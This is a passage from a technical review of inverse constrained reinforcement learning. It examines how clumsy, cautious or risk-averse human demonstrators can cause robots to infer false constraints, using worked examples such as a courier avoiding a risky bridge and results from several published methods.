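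One of their examples shows how much the inference depends on assuming the demonstrator is optimal. On a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden area, four demonstrations leave 256 possible sets of forbidden cells, including the empty set, if the observer uses only the fact that the visited cells are safe. Only three remain if the observer also rules out sets that would have let the demonstrator take a shorter path. If the observer can't limit how far the demonstrator might fall short of optimal, all 256 remain possible.

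Chou and colleagues also describe a compromise, which gives each doubtful path a probability of being unsafe. If the shortest permitted path is equally likely to be any length between 10 and 12 metres, an 11-metre path has a 50% chance of breaking a rule. The algorithm then requires the cells along that path to have probabilities of being unsafe that add up to at least 0.5.

They tested this on people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees. If a person's drive had length $\ell$, the algorithm treated any drive shorter than $0.9\,\ell$ as certainly unsafe, and lowered the probability steadily to zero between $0.9\,\ell$ and $\ell$. The learned map had the largest error in any of their experiments, which they expected because the algorithm can mislabel some paths. The layout also differed from the other tests, so the drivers may not be the only cause. The theoretical guarantee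 is weak here because the method can still mark a safe place as unsafe if it is no further from the real obstacle than the car could travel in 19.1 seconds, the duration of the longest drive.

### Why more recordings of a habit make things worse

The Boltzmann demonstrator allows for mistakes but assumes they are independent. With a reward of minus 1 point per metre and no rule, a Boltzmann walker would take the 10-metre path on 67% of trips, the 11-metre path on 24% and the 12-metre path on 9%. A single recording of the 12-metre path is 11 times as probable if a rule forbids the other two paths. Ten such recordings together are about 29 billion times as probable under that rule as without it.

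Someone who learned the 12-metre path years ago and never reconsidered it would produce these same recordings. Ten repetitions of one habit are one piece of evidence, but the Boltzmann model counts them as ten. The bound $\delta$ avoids this problem, because under it ten walks of 12 metres support the same conclusion as one. Recordings of people with different goals help only if those people don't share the habit.

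### The margin in positive-unlabelled learning

The classifier method that Peng and Billard developed uses a similar bound. They call it positive-unlabelled constraint learning, because it has examples known to be allowed (the demonstrations) and examples of unknown status (the learned policy's trajectories). If $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory and $\tau^D$ is the demonstration from the same starting point, the method looks for violations only in trajectories that satisfy

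$$(1-\delta)\,r(\tau)\ge r(\tau^D).$$

If the demonstrator earned 8 points and $\delta$ is 20%, a trajectory is suspect only if it earned at least 10. The user sets $\delta$ based on how confident they are in the demonstrator.

This formula works only for positive rewards, but the reward in Peng and Billard's reaching tasks is minus the length of the path. For a 12-metre demonstration and a margin of 20%, a 15-metre path passes the test, because $0.8\times(-15)=-12$. The method therefore treats some paths as suspect even though they are worse than the demonstration. If their code follows the printed formula, the effect on the results was small, because they used a margin of 3% in the three-dimensional task and 0 in the two-dimensional one.

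Even with a margin of 0, the test is flawed because it accepts ties. If two equally short paths lead round a table and the demonstrator always goes left, the right-hand path becomes suspect. The only remaining safeguard is the second filter, which ignores states close to a demonstrated one, but the right-hand path is too far away to be ignored.

That second filter also determines how the method treats caution. In the three-dimensional task, it initially kept states within 0.03 of a demonstration from becoming forbidden examples. If a demonstrator stays 0.10 away from a cup, the method can still find false violations in the remaining 0.07.

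The learned constraints in this task marked a region about twice the size of the truly forbidden one. Peng and Billard trained the policy in two ways. In both cases the learned constraint covered at least 94% of the truly forbidden region, but only 48% of what it marked was truly forbidden in one case and 42% in the other. The resulting policies broke the rule in fewer than 1% of steps. Peng and Billard varied the distance threshold but not $\delta$, so the experiment does not show how much of the excess came from imperfect demonstrations and how much from having only ten of them.

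Another of their tests shows how a method can learn a preference as a rule. They imagined users who want a robot arm to move more slowly than it can, with a vertical speed of at most 0.19 metres per second instead of 0.58. The method learned the limits from 30 demonstrations, and its policy exceeded them in only 3.5% of steps, compared with 28% for the neural-network method of Anwar and colleagues. The demonstrator in this test was a program trained to obey the limits, so inferring a rule was correct. A nervous beginner who lifts things slowly would produce similar recordings, and a robot that learned the same limits from them would take three times as long as necessary over every lift.

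A companion paper, *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024), assumes that demonstrators and the learned policy visit the permitted places in similar proportions. The classifier estimates the share of visits to a place that come from demonstrators. In two of the three tasks, the method forbids the place if that share is at most 0.2. Suppose a cautious driver uses a narrow but lawful gap one fifth as often as the reward-seeking learned policy does. The driver's share is $1/(1+5) \approx 0.17$, so the method forbids the gap. If the driver used it a third as often, the share would be 0.25 and the gap would stay permitted.

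The companion paper also describes how a clumsy learner can create false rules. If the policy trains badly and reaches harmless places that no demonstrator visits, the classifier marks them as forbidden. The next policy has fewer places to go and does even worse. To prevent this, Peng and Billard discard any trajectory that doesn't earn at least as much as the demonstration, or at least 5% more in two of the tasks. This works less well with a poor demonstrator, because more of the policy's stray trajectories will earn enough to be kept.

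### A constraint that makes any demonstrator look optimal

Gaurav and colleagues suspect that, given a suboptimal demonstrator, their method would find constraints that make the demonstrator's behaviour optimal. They do not test this, but for the idealised version of the method it follows from their convergence theorem. The theorem does not require the demonstrator to be optimal under the true rule, so the search still ends at the demonstrator's policy, which is then the best policy that the learned constraint allows.

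The cost function in their proof shows how this happens. It amounts to the rule "do not earn more than the demonstrator". In this example, each path earns 20 points minus its length, which keeps the rewards positive, and the budget is 3.

| Path | Reward | Cost in the proof | Within the budget of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m (recorded) | 8 | 3.00 | Yes |
| 11 m | 9 | 3.38 | No |
| 10 m | 10 | 3.75 | No |

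This works just as well for a walker who takes a 19-metre path, for whom every shorter path would be too costly. The theorem therefore guarantees that the method will copy poor performance as well as good.

The algorithm that Gaurav and colleagues actually ran lacks this guarantee, so it might not fit every mistake. Their tests on slippery grids don't show whether it does, because they made the environment unreliable rather than the demonstrator's choices. In Papadimitriou and Brown's comparison, the method placed a position limit far too close to the robots' starting point, but this doesn't settle the question either, because the demonstrations came from the best of their groups. A direct test would use one task with one true constraint and compare the constraints learned from demonstrators of decreasing skill.

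### Places the demonstrator could not escape from

Even the most skilled demonstrator's behavior can lead to a false rule being inferred if the vehicle is slow to respond. This is why the constraints that Qadri and colleagues studied include every state from which a collision is inevitable. A driver trying only to avoid the obstacle must also stay out of those states, so safe recordings can't show whether a separate rule forbids them.

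Their experiment with an agile and a sluggish vehicle shows that the learned constraint depends on how well the vehicle can manoeuvre. Both moved forward at 0.6 by default. The agile one could change this by up to 1.5 in either direction, and the sluggish one by up to 0.7. Disturbances could push the vehicle at up to 0.6 along each axis. In full reverse, the agile vehicle backed away at 0.9, so it could overcome a head-on push of 0.6 towards the obstacle. The sluggish one backed away at only 0.1, so once it was too close, a strong enough push would carry it into the obstacle. The sluggish vehicle therefore had to avoid a larger region, and the constraint learned from it was also larger.

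In their proof, the learned cost of a state $s$ after one round is

$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{policy}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{demo}}(s)},$$

where the two $\rho$ terms measure how often the unconstrained policy and the demonstrator visit $s$. Wherever the demonstrator never goes, the denominator is zero and the cost is infinite. A cautious driver who never comes within a metre of a wall violates the proof's assumption that the demonstrator visits every safe state, and the formula gives that metre the same infinite cost as an unavoidable crash.

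Such a constraint is too strict for a more agile vehicle, as in the earlier example of a robot with better brakes. According to Qadri and colleagues, its effect on a less agile vehicle depends on how agile the first one is. If the first vehicle is so agile that it can always avoid the obstacle, its constraint is the obstacle itself, and a sluggish vehicle can use it without becoming too cautious. If the first vehicle is only moderately agile, they argue that its constraint would make a sluggish one too cautious.

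The second claim doesn't hold when the agile vehicle can do everything the sluggish one can, as in their two models. The agile vehicle can then do whatever keeps the sluggish one safe, so a safe sluggish vehicle never passes through a state from which the agile one would be doomed. The constraint forbids extra states, but a safe sluggish vehicle has to avoid those anyway. The constraint is too strict only when it is applied to a vehicle with options that the demonstrator lacked.

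The same thing happens when a person steers a robot through a clumsy interface. Suppose a robot moving at 2 metres per second can stop within half a metre, but its operator needs half a second to react. The robot travels a metre before braking begins, so a careful operator never lets it come within 1.5 metres of a wall at full speed. The learned constraint then forbids full speed within 1.5 metres of a wall. When the robot later drives itself, without the operator's delay, the constraint is a metre too strict. An allowance $\delta$ helps only if it covers the time lost by slowing down early, which is a larger share of a short trip than of a long one.

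As future work, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a separate constraint for each of several vehicles and forbidding only what every constraint forbids. The same idea might work for interfaces if people demonstrated the task with a joystick, with a keyboard and by guiding the robot by hand. The combined constraint would leave out a margin that people keep with only one interface, but it would also leave out a real ban that users of one interface often broke.

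### Learning from optimality without unsafe data

The method that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026 relies on optimality more heavily than most. It never sees a violation, so it has to create its own examples of forbidden behaviour:

1. Learn a model of how the robot moves from the demonstrations.
2. Take a stretch of 24 recorded steps and randomly change the demonstrator's actions, 64 times.
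3. Predict the result of each variation, and add an estimate of the reward still to come after the last step.
4. Keep every variation that scores higher than the demonstrator's own actions under the same model.
5. Train the constraint network to mark these variations as forbidden.

Their proof that such variations break the rule requires exact predictions and an optimal demonstrator. It has no allowance like $\delta$, so in the path example, a predicted path of 11.9 metres would count as a violation.

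In practice the method may tolerate some small errors, because the variations are random. A random change is unlikely to smooth out a slight wobble over 24 steps, so it will rarely beat a demonstrator who is only a little unsteady. A demonstrator who is simply slow is probably easier to beat when the reward is for speed, since many random changes will make the robot go faster. The method would then infer a speed limit from the demonstrator's slowness.

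Zhang and colleagues checked their selection method by measuring how many of the variations it kept broke the true rule. The share was between 92% and 100% on five simulated robots, so up to 8% of the kept variations were wrongly treated as violations, even with demonstrators from a standard benchmark. They did not test deliberately poor demonstrators, who would probably raise this error rate.

A simpler version of the method, which is told that the rule is a position limit and infers only its location, shows most clearly what happens when optimality fails. From one recording of each robot, it placed the limit for HalfCheetah at −2.98, very close to the true value of −3, but placed the limit for Ant at −2.05, nearly a metre too strict. Zhang and colleagues link this error to the Ant recording, which satisfied the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for optimality less well. Under these conditions,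 only a limit that the robot touches can explain its behaviour, so the method must place the limit at the furthest point the robot reached going backwards. A cautious robot that always turned round a metre early would therefore give a limit a metre too strict.

The full method combines the variations with these optimality conditions. To see what each contributes, Zhang and colleagues applied the learned constraints to a large set of recorded steps, some of which broke the rule. The table shows the share of steps that each version allowed.

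| Robot and rule | True rule | Variations only | Optimality conditions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Ant, joint speeds | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah, position | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker, speed limit | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

With variations alone, the method forbade everything. With both parts, it was much closer to the true rule but still allowed too few steps on every robot, and on Hopper it allowed only about half as many as it should have. The method was too strict even with demonstrators trained for the task, so any strictness that a clumsy or cautious demonstrator caused would add to that.

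One term in the training objective tends to make the learned constraint too strict when the demonstrator is cautious. It penalises the network for placing the demonstrated steps far inside the permitted region, which assumes that demonstrators work close to the limit. Zhang and colleagues removed this term from a reduced version of the method, which kept the variations but left out most of the optimality conditions. The share of allowed steps rose on all five robots, and on Hopper it rose from 9% to 45%, almost exactly the true share.

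Their test on four simulated mazes can't show whether the method is too strict overall. The learned constraints overlapped the true obstacles better than those of a rival method that also received possibly unsafe data (0.71 against 0.43, where 1 is a perfect match). But for every method, the researchers marked the highest-scoring 15% of the map as forbidden. This fixed the size of the forbidden area, so the test measured only whether each method put it in the right place.

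The method could easily allow for imperfect demonstrators by keeping a variation only if it beat the demonstrator by more than a chosen margin. Zhang and colleagues tried a different rule, which keeps the best-scoring quarter of the variations and so treats a quarter of them as violations even if the demonstrator was only slightly careless.

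## Can a risk-averse demonstrator be told apart from a rule-follower?

A person who prefers a certain 5 points to a gamble worth 7 on average is risk-averse. This preference isn't a mistake, and it may not come from a rule. Most constraint inference methods assume that demonstrators judge options by their average reward, so a risk-averse demonstrator who turns down the gamble looks like someone who isn't allowed to take it.

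### A bridge that fails one time in ten

Suppose a courier can reach a village by road or over a bridge. The road always earns 5 points. A successful bridge crossing earns 10 points, but 10% of crossings fail and lose 20 points, so the bridge averages $0.9\times10-0.1\times20=7$ points. The courier always takes the road.

Either a ban on the bridge or a chance constraint that forbids any crossing with more than a 5% risk of failure would explain this. The limit has to apply to each crossing, because a limit on the average risk over all trips would let the courier cross on every second trip.

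The courier may also have no rule and judge each option by its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome over a set fraction of cases, taken from the worst end. For a fraction of 20%, half of the worst crossings are failures and half are ordinary crossings, so their average is $(-20+10)/2=-5$. Every road trip yields 5, so the courier takes the road.

Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula for CVaR that also handles outcomes like these. Turned round to apply to rewards, it is

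$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\zeta}\sum_i p_i\,\zeta_i\,Z_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\zeta_i\le\tfrac1\alpha,\;\;\sum_i p_i\,\zeta_i=1 .$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $Z_i$, and $\alpha$ is the worst fraction of outcomes considered. The weights $\zeta_i$ can make a bad outcome up to $1/\alpha$ times as likely. With $\alpha=0.2$, the failure rate rises from 10% to 50%, and the average falls to −5. The courier therefore behaves like someone who cares only about averages but believes the bridge fails half the time.

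More recordings of the same trip won't separate these explanations. A Boltzmann courier with no rule and no aversion to risk would take the road on only 12% of trips, so ten trips by road in a row would be strong evidence for a ban. But a Boltzmann courier who uses CVaR would take the road more than 99.99% of the time, so the same ten trips are almost as probable without a ban as with one.

Changing the bridge does distinguish them. The table adds a fourth courier, who considers only the worst 5% of cases. For each of the two CVaR couriers, the number in brackets is the bridge's value to that courier.

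| How the courier decides | Fails 10%, pays 10 | Fails 1%, pays 10 | Fails 10%, pays 40 | Fails 1%, pays 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge is banned | Road | Road | Road | Road |
| No crossing with over 5% risk | Road | Bridge | Road | Bridge |
| CVaR, worst 20% | Road (−5) | Bridge (8.5) | Bridge (10) | Bridge (37) |
| CVaR, worst 5% | Road (−20) | Road (4) | Road (−20) | Bridge (28) |

Either repairing the bridge or raising its payoff is enough to show that the courier who considers the worst 20% of outcomes has no ban. The courier who considers the worst 5% stays on the road in both cases, as a banned courier would. When 10% of crossings fail, the worst 5% are all failures, so no payoff is high enough. Showing that this courier has no ban takes both changes together. A courier who considers only the worst possible outcome will cross only if failure is impossible.

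A fixed penalty of 3 points for crossing would produce the same choices as the 20% courier in all four columns. A bridge that never fails and is worth 6 points would distinguish the two. The penalty would reduce its value to 3, which is less than the road's, while the risk-averse courier would have no reason to avoid it. All these tests require the courier to know about the change, because someone who hasn't heard about the repairs will stay on the road whatever their reason for avoiding the bridge.

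Most constraint inference requires knowing the reward, but when outcomes are random, that isn't enough to tell risk aversion from rule-following. The observer can know every payoff and still not know how the courier weighs gambles between them.

### Estimating the odds a person guards against

Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning estimates a person's attitude to risk from their behaviour. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, assume that the demonstrator chooses the action $u$ that solves

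$$\min_u\;\max_{q\in\mathcal P}\;\sum_j q_j\,g_j(u),$$

where $g_j(u)$ is the cost of the action if event $j$ happens and $q_j$ is the probability of that event. The set $\mathcal P$, called the risk envelope, contains all the odds that the demonstrator guards against. A risk-neutral person's envelope contains only the true odds, and the envelope of someone who always prepares for the worst contains every possible set of odds. For the courier who considers the worst 20%, it contains failure rates from 0 to 50%.

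The algorithm starts with every possible set of odds and removes those inconsistent with the recordings. In the bridge example, a courier who refuses the bridge when it pays 10 must guard against a failure rate of at least 17%, because at lower rates the bridge is worth more than the road. If the same courier crosses when the bridge pays 40, the highest rate they guard against is at most 58%. For continuous actions such as steering, Singh and colleagues solve a linear program, based on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, for each recorded action. If the demonstrator is optimal, the estimated envelope always contains the true one, so with few recordings the method overestimates their caution. In a simulated system with three possible events, the estimate was close to the true envelope after about 20 demonstrations.

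The same calculation gives a warning sign when the demonstrator is really following a rule. Suppose the bridge still fails 10% of the time, and a courier who is banned from it keeps refusing as the payoff rises. Caution alone can explain the refusals only if the highest failure rate in the envelope is at least 58% when the bridge pays 40, 79% when it pays 100 and 98% when it pays 1,000. For a courier who instead uses CVaR over the worst 20%, the rate needed to explain the refusals never exceeds 50%.

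People also avoid odds they don't know. Singh and colleagues describe the Ellsberg paradox, in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. People prefer to draw from the first urn when red wins 10 dollars, and also when black does. No single belief about the second urn explains both choices, but an envelope containing every possible mixture does. Similarly, a courier might avoid a new bridge only because nobody has published its failure rate, and that avoidance could look like a rule against unfamiliar bridges.

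### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Singh and colleagues tested their method on ten people in a driving simulator. Each had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car did nothing, accelerated or braked (30% probability each), or changed lanes (10%). The participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After each participant had practised for a minute, the researchers used one minute of driving to train the model and another to test it.

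The researchers compared their risk-sensitive model with a risk-neutral version that also learned how much each driver cared about distance, speed and smoothness. The table shows how much the risk-sensitive model reduced the error in predicting the gap between the cars for three of the drivers.

| Driver | Behaviour | Inferred attitude | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Stayed about 6 car lengths back | Guarded against the leader braking 50% to 85% of the time | 22.0% |
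| 5 | Braked early several times | Expected little braking, unsure how often the leader would accelerate | 13.3% |
| 4 | Stayed about 3 car lengths back | No clear bias or uncertainty | 2.6% |

The reduction averaged 10.6% across all ten drivers. The risk-sensitive model includes the risk-neutral one as a special case, so it should fit the training data at least as well, but these gains were on held-out driving. They were largest for drivers the model classed as most averse to risk or to unknown odds. When driver 2 came within four car lengths, the risk-sensitive model assigned about 89% probability to the braking that followed, while the risk-neutral model suggested closing the gap further. The account of driver 5 is less convincing, because a driver who thinks the leader will rarely brake has little reason to keep braking early.

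For driver 2, the two models learned similar weights for distance, speed and smoothness, so Singh and colleagues argue that changing the weights can't replace a model of risk. But neither model included a rule such as "stay at least five car lengths back", which could explain driver 2's behaviour as well. The motorway experiment by Gaurav and colleagues instead treated the gaps that drivers kept as a constraint. Researchers could test the two explanations in the simulator by making the leading car brake less often and telling the drivers so. Drivers should then move closer if they were being cautious, but not if they were keeping a minimum distance. In the study, the probabilities governing the leading car's behaviour stayed the same throughout.

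### Losses that count for more than gains

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, describe attitudes to risk with a few parameters borrowed from behavioural economics. Their agent compares each outcome with what it expected, and a disappointment can count for more than an equal pleasant surprise. In the simplest version, the agent multiplies pleasant surprises by $1-\kappa$ and disappointments by $1+\kappa$. The value $v$ of the bridge is then the number at which the two sides balance:

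$$0.9\,(1-\kappa)(10-v)=0.1\,(1+\kappa)(20+v).$$

With $\kappa=0$ the bridge is worth 7, its average payoff. With $\kappa=0.5$ disappointments count three times as much as pleasant surprises, so the bridge is worth only 2.5 and the courier takes the road. If a successful crossing paid 40, the bridge would be worth 25 and the courier would cross. For any $\kappa$ below 1, the courier crosses if the payoff is high enough, so this model can't reproduce a ban at every payoff. CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes can do so when the bridge fails 10% of the time.

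A richer version uses prospect theory, in which people typically avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. Someone who is behind on the day's earnings might cross a bridge they avoid on good days. An observer who had inferred a ban on the bridge would probably record those crossings as lapses.

To infer the parameters, the algorithm computes the value of each action under the current guess, converts the values to Boltzmann choice probabilities and compares these with the recorded choices. It then adjusts the parameters by gradient descent. Differentiating the values is the hard part, and Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that the derivative solves an equation much like the one for the values. Their error bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits to a state. With two actions, it takes about 3,500 visits to estimate the choice probabilities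 to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, even if the model fits the recordings perfectly.

They tested the method on a grid and on a model of ride-sharing passengers responding to price changes, with probabilities and rewards built from a ride-sharing company's prices and travel times. The passengers raise the same question as the courier, since one who turns down an expensive ride may have a spending limit or may experience any price above the usual one as a loss.

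### Choosing situations that reveal more

An observer who controls part of the environment can speed up the inference. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the learner chooses which event happens next. The learner simulates possible responses to each event, estimates which part of the risk envelope each response would test, and favours events that would test untested parts.

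They compared choosing the events with using random ones on six randomly generated systems, running each method 30 times for 100 steps. Choosing the events made the predictions improve faster and vary less between runs. They also recorded a person following a simulated car in one continuous session, and worked out afterwards which manoeuvre the learner would have favoured at the most informative moment. It gave acceleration a probability of 42%, against 38% for keeping the same speed. That small preference is weak evidence about whether the method helps with people. The researchers didn't run a separate session with learner-chosen events because people change their driving style between sessions.

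The method searches for events that narrow down a risk envelope, so it assumes that caution explains the behaviour. It could instead search for events where a ban and a risk envelope predict different behaviour, such as the repaired bridge. That would be difficult because Chen and colleagues assume that the person's beliefs about the odds stay fixed, while an experiment to separate caution from rules would need those beliefs to change. If the learner makes the leading car brake less often, people may notice and adjust, but a driver who doesn't notice gives no information about whether caution or a rule explains the behaviour.

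### Inferring the gamble

Singh and colleagues infer an attitude to known gambles. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the attitude as given and infer the gambles. They treat the reward for each step as random and estimate its whole distribution. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrator does at least as well on average as the learned policy. Their method asks for more. For every threshold, the demonstrator should be no more likely than the learned policy to end up below it. The loss measures how far this fails:

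$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big[F_E(z)-F_\pi(z)\big]_+\,dz,$$

where $F_E(z)$ and $F_\pi(z)$ are the probabilities that the demonstrator and the policy get a total reward of at most $z$, and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. For the courier on the road and a policy that always crosses the bridge, the loss is 4.5 with the original payoffs. It comes entirely from totals between 5 and 10, which the road never exceeds and the bridge usually does. The method would reduce it by changing its estimate of what the bridge or the road pays.

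In one test, an agent on a 5-by-5 grid could go to a goal with a reliable reward or to one whose reward had the same average but varied a lot. The risk-averse demonstrator chose the reliable goal in 9 of 10 recordings. The method being tested identified both goals as valuable and the avoided goal's reward as uncertain, while a Bayesian method that matched only averages missed the uncertainty. A constraint method could have inferred from the same ten recordings a rule against the variable goal that the demonstrator broke once.

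The result depends on assuming the right attitude to risk. By default, Wu and colleagues use CVaR over the worst 5%, and they leave learning the risk measure from demonstrations to future work. They report that the method still works if the assumed risk measure is not too far from the demonstrator's. If the observer assumed a risk-neutral demonstrator, the natural explanation for the recordings would be a lower average reward at the avoided goal.

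In another test, they gave the simulated HalfCheetah robot a 10% chance of losing 70 points on every step above a certain speed, to represent rare breakdowns. They trained a risk-averse demonstrator on this reward and recorded ten trajectories. The policy they learned from these earned 3,469 points, close to the demonstrator's 3,540, while copying the recorded actions directly earned 2,828. If the demonstrator stayed below the threshold, a constraint method that knew only the ordinary reward for running would probably have inferred a speed limit rather than an aversion to risk.

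### Caution inside the constraint

Xu and Liu combine caution and rules in one model. Their method, uncertainty-aware ICRL, averages the reward as usual but applies CVaR to the cost:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi\big[R(\tau)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{CVaR}_\alpha\big[C(\tau)\big]\le\beta .$$

The limit applies to the average cost of the most expensive fraction $\alpha$ of trips. With $\alpha=1$, it is the usual limit on the average over all trips, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0, it becomes a limit on every trip. Under an average limit of 3 units, the delivery robot could go fast on one trip in three. If the same limit applies to the most expensive third of trips, the robot can go fast on only one trip in nine.

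A limit of 2.33 units on average use could also explain those trips. A headwind that adds half a unit to each route distinguishes the two explanations. The average limit then rules out even the slow route, which now uses 2.5 units, while the CVaR limit still allows the robot to take the slow route and occasionally the fast one.

Modelling the demonstrator's caution can prevent an observer from inferring false rules about places next to a forbidden one. On the windy path beside the flower bed, a step along the near edge lands the robot in the bed 10% of the time, compared with 2% along the far side. Suppose landing in the bed costs 1 and the limit on each step is 0.2. A robot that uses the average cost over all cases can take either side. A robot that uses the average over the worst quarter of cases gives the near edge a cost of $0.1/0.25=0.4$ and avoids it. If the demonstrator is the cautious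 robot but the observer assumes it uses the overall average, the observer has to conclude that the near edge is forbidden. An observer who assumes the right amount of caution needs no extra rule. An observer who assumes too much can miss a real ban on the near edge by attributing the robot's avoidance to caution.

Xu and Liu set $\alpha$ by hand for each task, so their method doesn't estimate how cautious the demonstrator was. They tested it on the benchmark's five simulated robots, with random noise added to the movements. The table compares its results with those of the ICRL method of Anwar and colleagues, averaged over four training runs. The reward is again counted only up to the first violation.

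| Robot | $\alpha$ | Violation rate: ICRL | Violation rate: Xu and Liu | Reward: ICRL | Reward: Xu and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.25 | 67% | 7% | 343 | 1,714 |
| Pendulum | 0.25 | 93% | 52% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Ant | 0.95 | 52% | 42% | 965 | 1,314 |
| Swimmer | 0.95 | 90% | 86% | 91 | 177 |
| Walker | 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 167 | 400 |

The violation rate fell most on the two robots with $\alpha=0.25$. Under the paper's formula, an $\alpha$ of 0.95 is almost the same as averaging, because it can make a bad outcome at most 1.05 times as likely. On Ant, three of the four rival methods violated the constraint less often than Xu and Liu's did. Caution alone can't explain the gains in reward on all five robots. Part of the gains probably comes from the method's other addition, a model that generates extra trajectories resembling the recorded ones, so that the constraint network has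 fewer unfamiliar steps to evaluate.

The budget in these tests was $10^{-8}$, so it made almost no difference whether the limit applied to the average cost or to CVaR. When costs can't be negative, CVaR over the worst quarter is at most four times the average, so both limits ban nearly all cost. The benefit must come from how CVaR affects training. In a separate experiment, Xu and Liu gave the robots the true rule. Training with CVaR led to fewer violations than training with averages in most cases, but it sometimes made the robots so cautious that they earned little reward. On a grid, the cautious agent stayed farther from the forbidden cells.

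Caution can also affect the learned rule. Xu and Liu found that adding more noise didn't always make their method perform worse. They explain that larger noise is easier for the method to detect, which makes the learned constraint stricter and violations rarer. If that is right, the network learned different constraints at different noise levels although the true rule never changed, so some of what it learned as a rule was a response to the noise.

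### An untested distinction

None of these studies fits a risk model and a constraint model to the same recordings to see which predicts better. Singh and colleagues compare their model with a risk-neutral one, Wu and colleagues with other ways of learning rewards or copying behaviour, and Xu and Liu with other constraint methods. The proposed difference between caution and rule-following therefore remains untested in this work.

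A fair test would fit both models to recordings from one set of odds and payoffs, then change each and compare the models' predictions. If the odds and payoffs stayed the same, both models could predict perfectly for the wrong reason, as they do for the courier.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose first that the courier is merely cautious and an observer infers a ban. If repairs then cut the bridge's failure rate to 1%, the bridge is worth 9.7 points on average, but a robot that follows the ban keeps taking the road and gives up 4.7 points per trip. The ban is also too lax elsewhere. Suppose a ferry opens that earns 10 points but sinks on 10% of trips, with the same loss of 20. The ban doesn't cover the ferry, so a robot that maximises its average reward will take it every time, even though the courier always refused that gamble.

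Now suppose the courier is not allowed to use the bridge because it is private property. If an observer reads the refusals as caution, a robot trained on that reading will trespass once the bridge becomes safe or profitable enough. The original recordings fit CVaR over any worst fraction below 60%, so they give little information about when that will happen. With a worst fraction of 20%, the robot starts to cross when the payoff exceeds 30 points, and with 40%, it starts at about 13.

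If the courier really has a 5% limit on the risk of each crossing, a robot that learned CVaR over the worst 20% of outcomes takes too much risk in some cases and too little in others. When the payoff is 40, it crosses a bridge that fails 10% of the time, twice the permitted risk. When the payoff is 10 and the bridge fails 4% of the time, it stays on the road although the rule allows it to cross.

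These errors appear only when conditions change, so a robot can pass every test in its training environment. *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) shows more generally that a mismatch between the training and operating environments can make inferred constraints unreliable and lead to unsafe movements. The paper proposes an algorithm for learning constraints that withstand such a mismatch. Even if the constraints withstood a change in the odds, a designer would not know from this whether the courier wanted to avoid the bridge or the risk.

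Until someone finds out whether the courier was following a rule or avoiding risk, a designer could let the robot use an option only if the inferred ban and the inferred caution both permit it. The robot would avoid both the ferry and the private bridge. If the courier was only cautious, the robot would also keep giving up 4.7 points per trip after the repairs.
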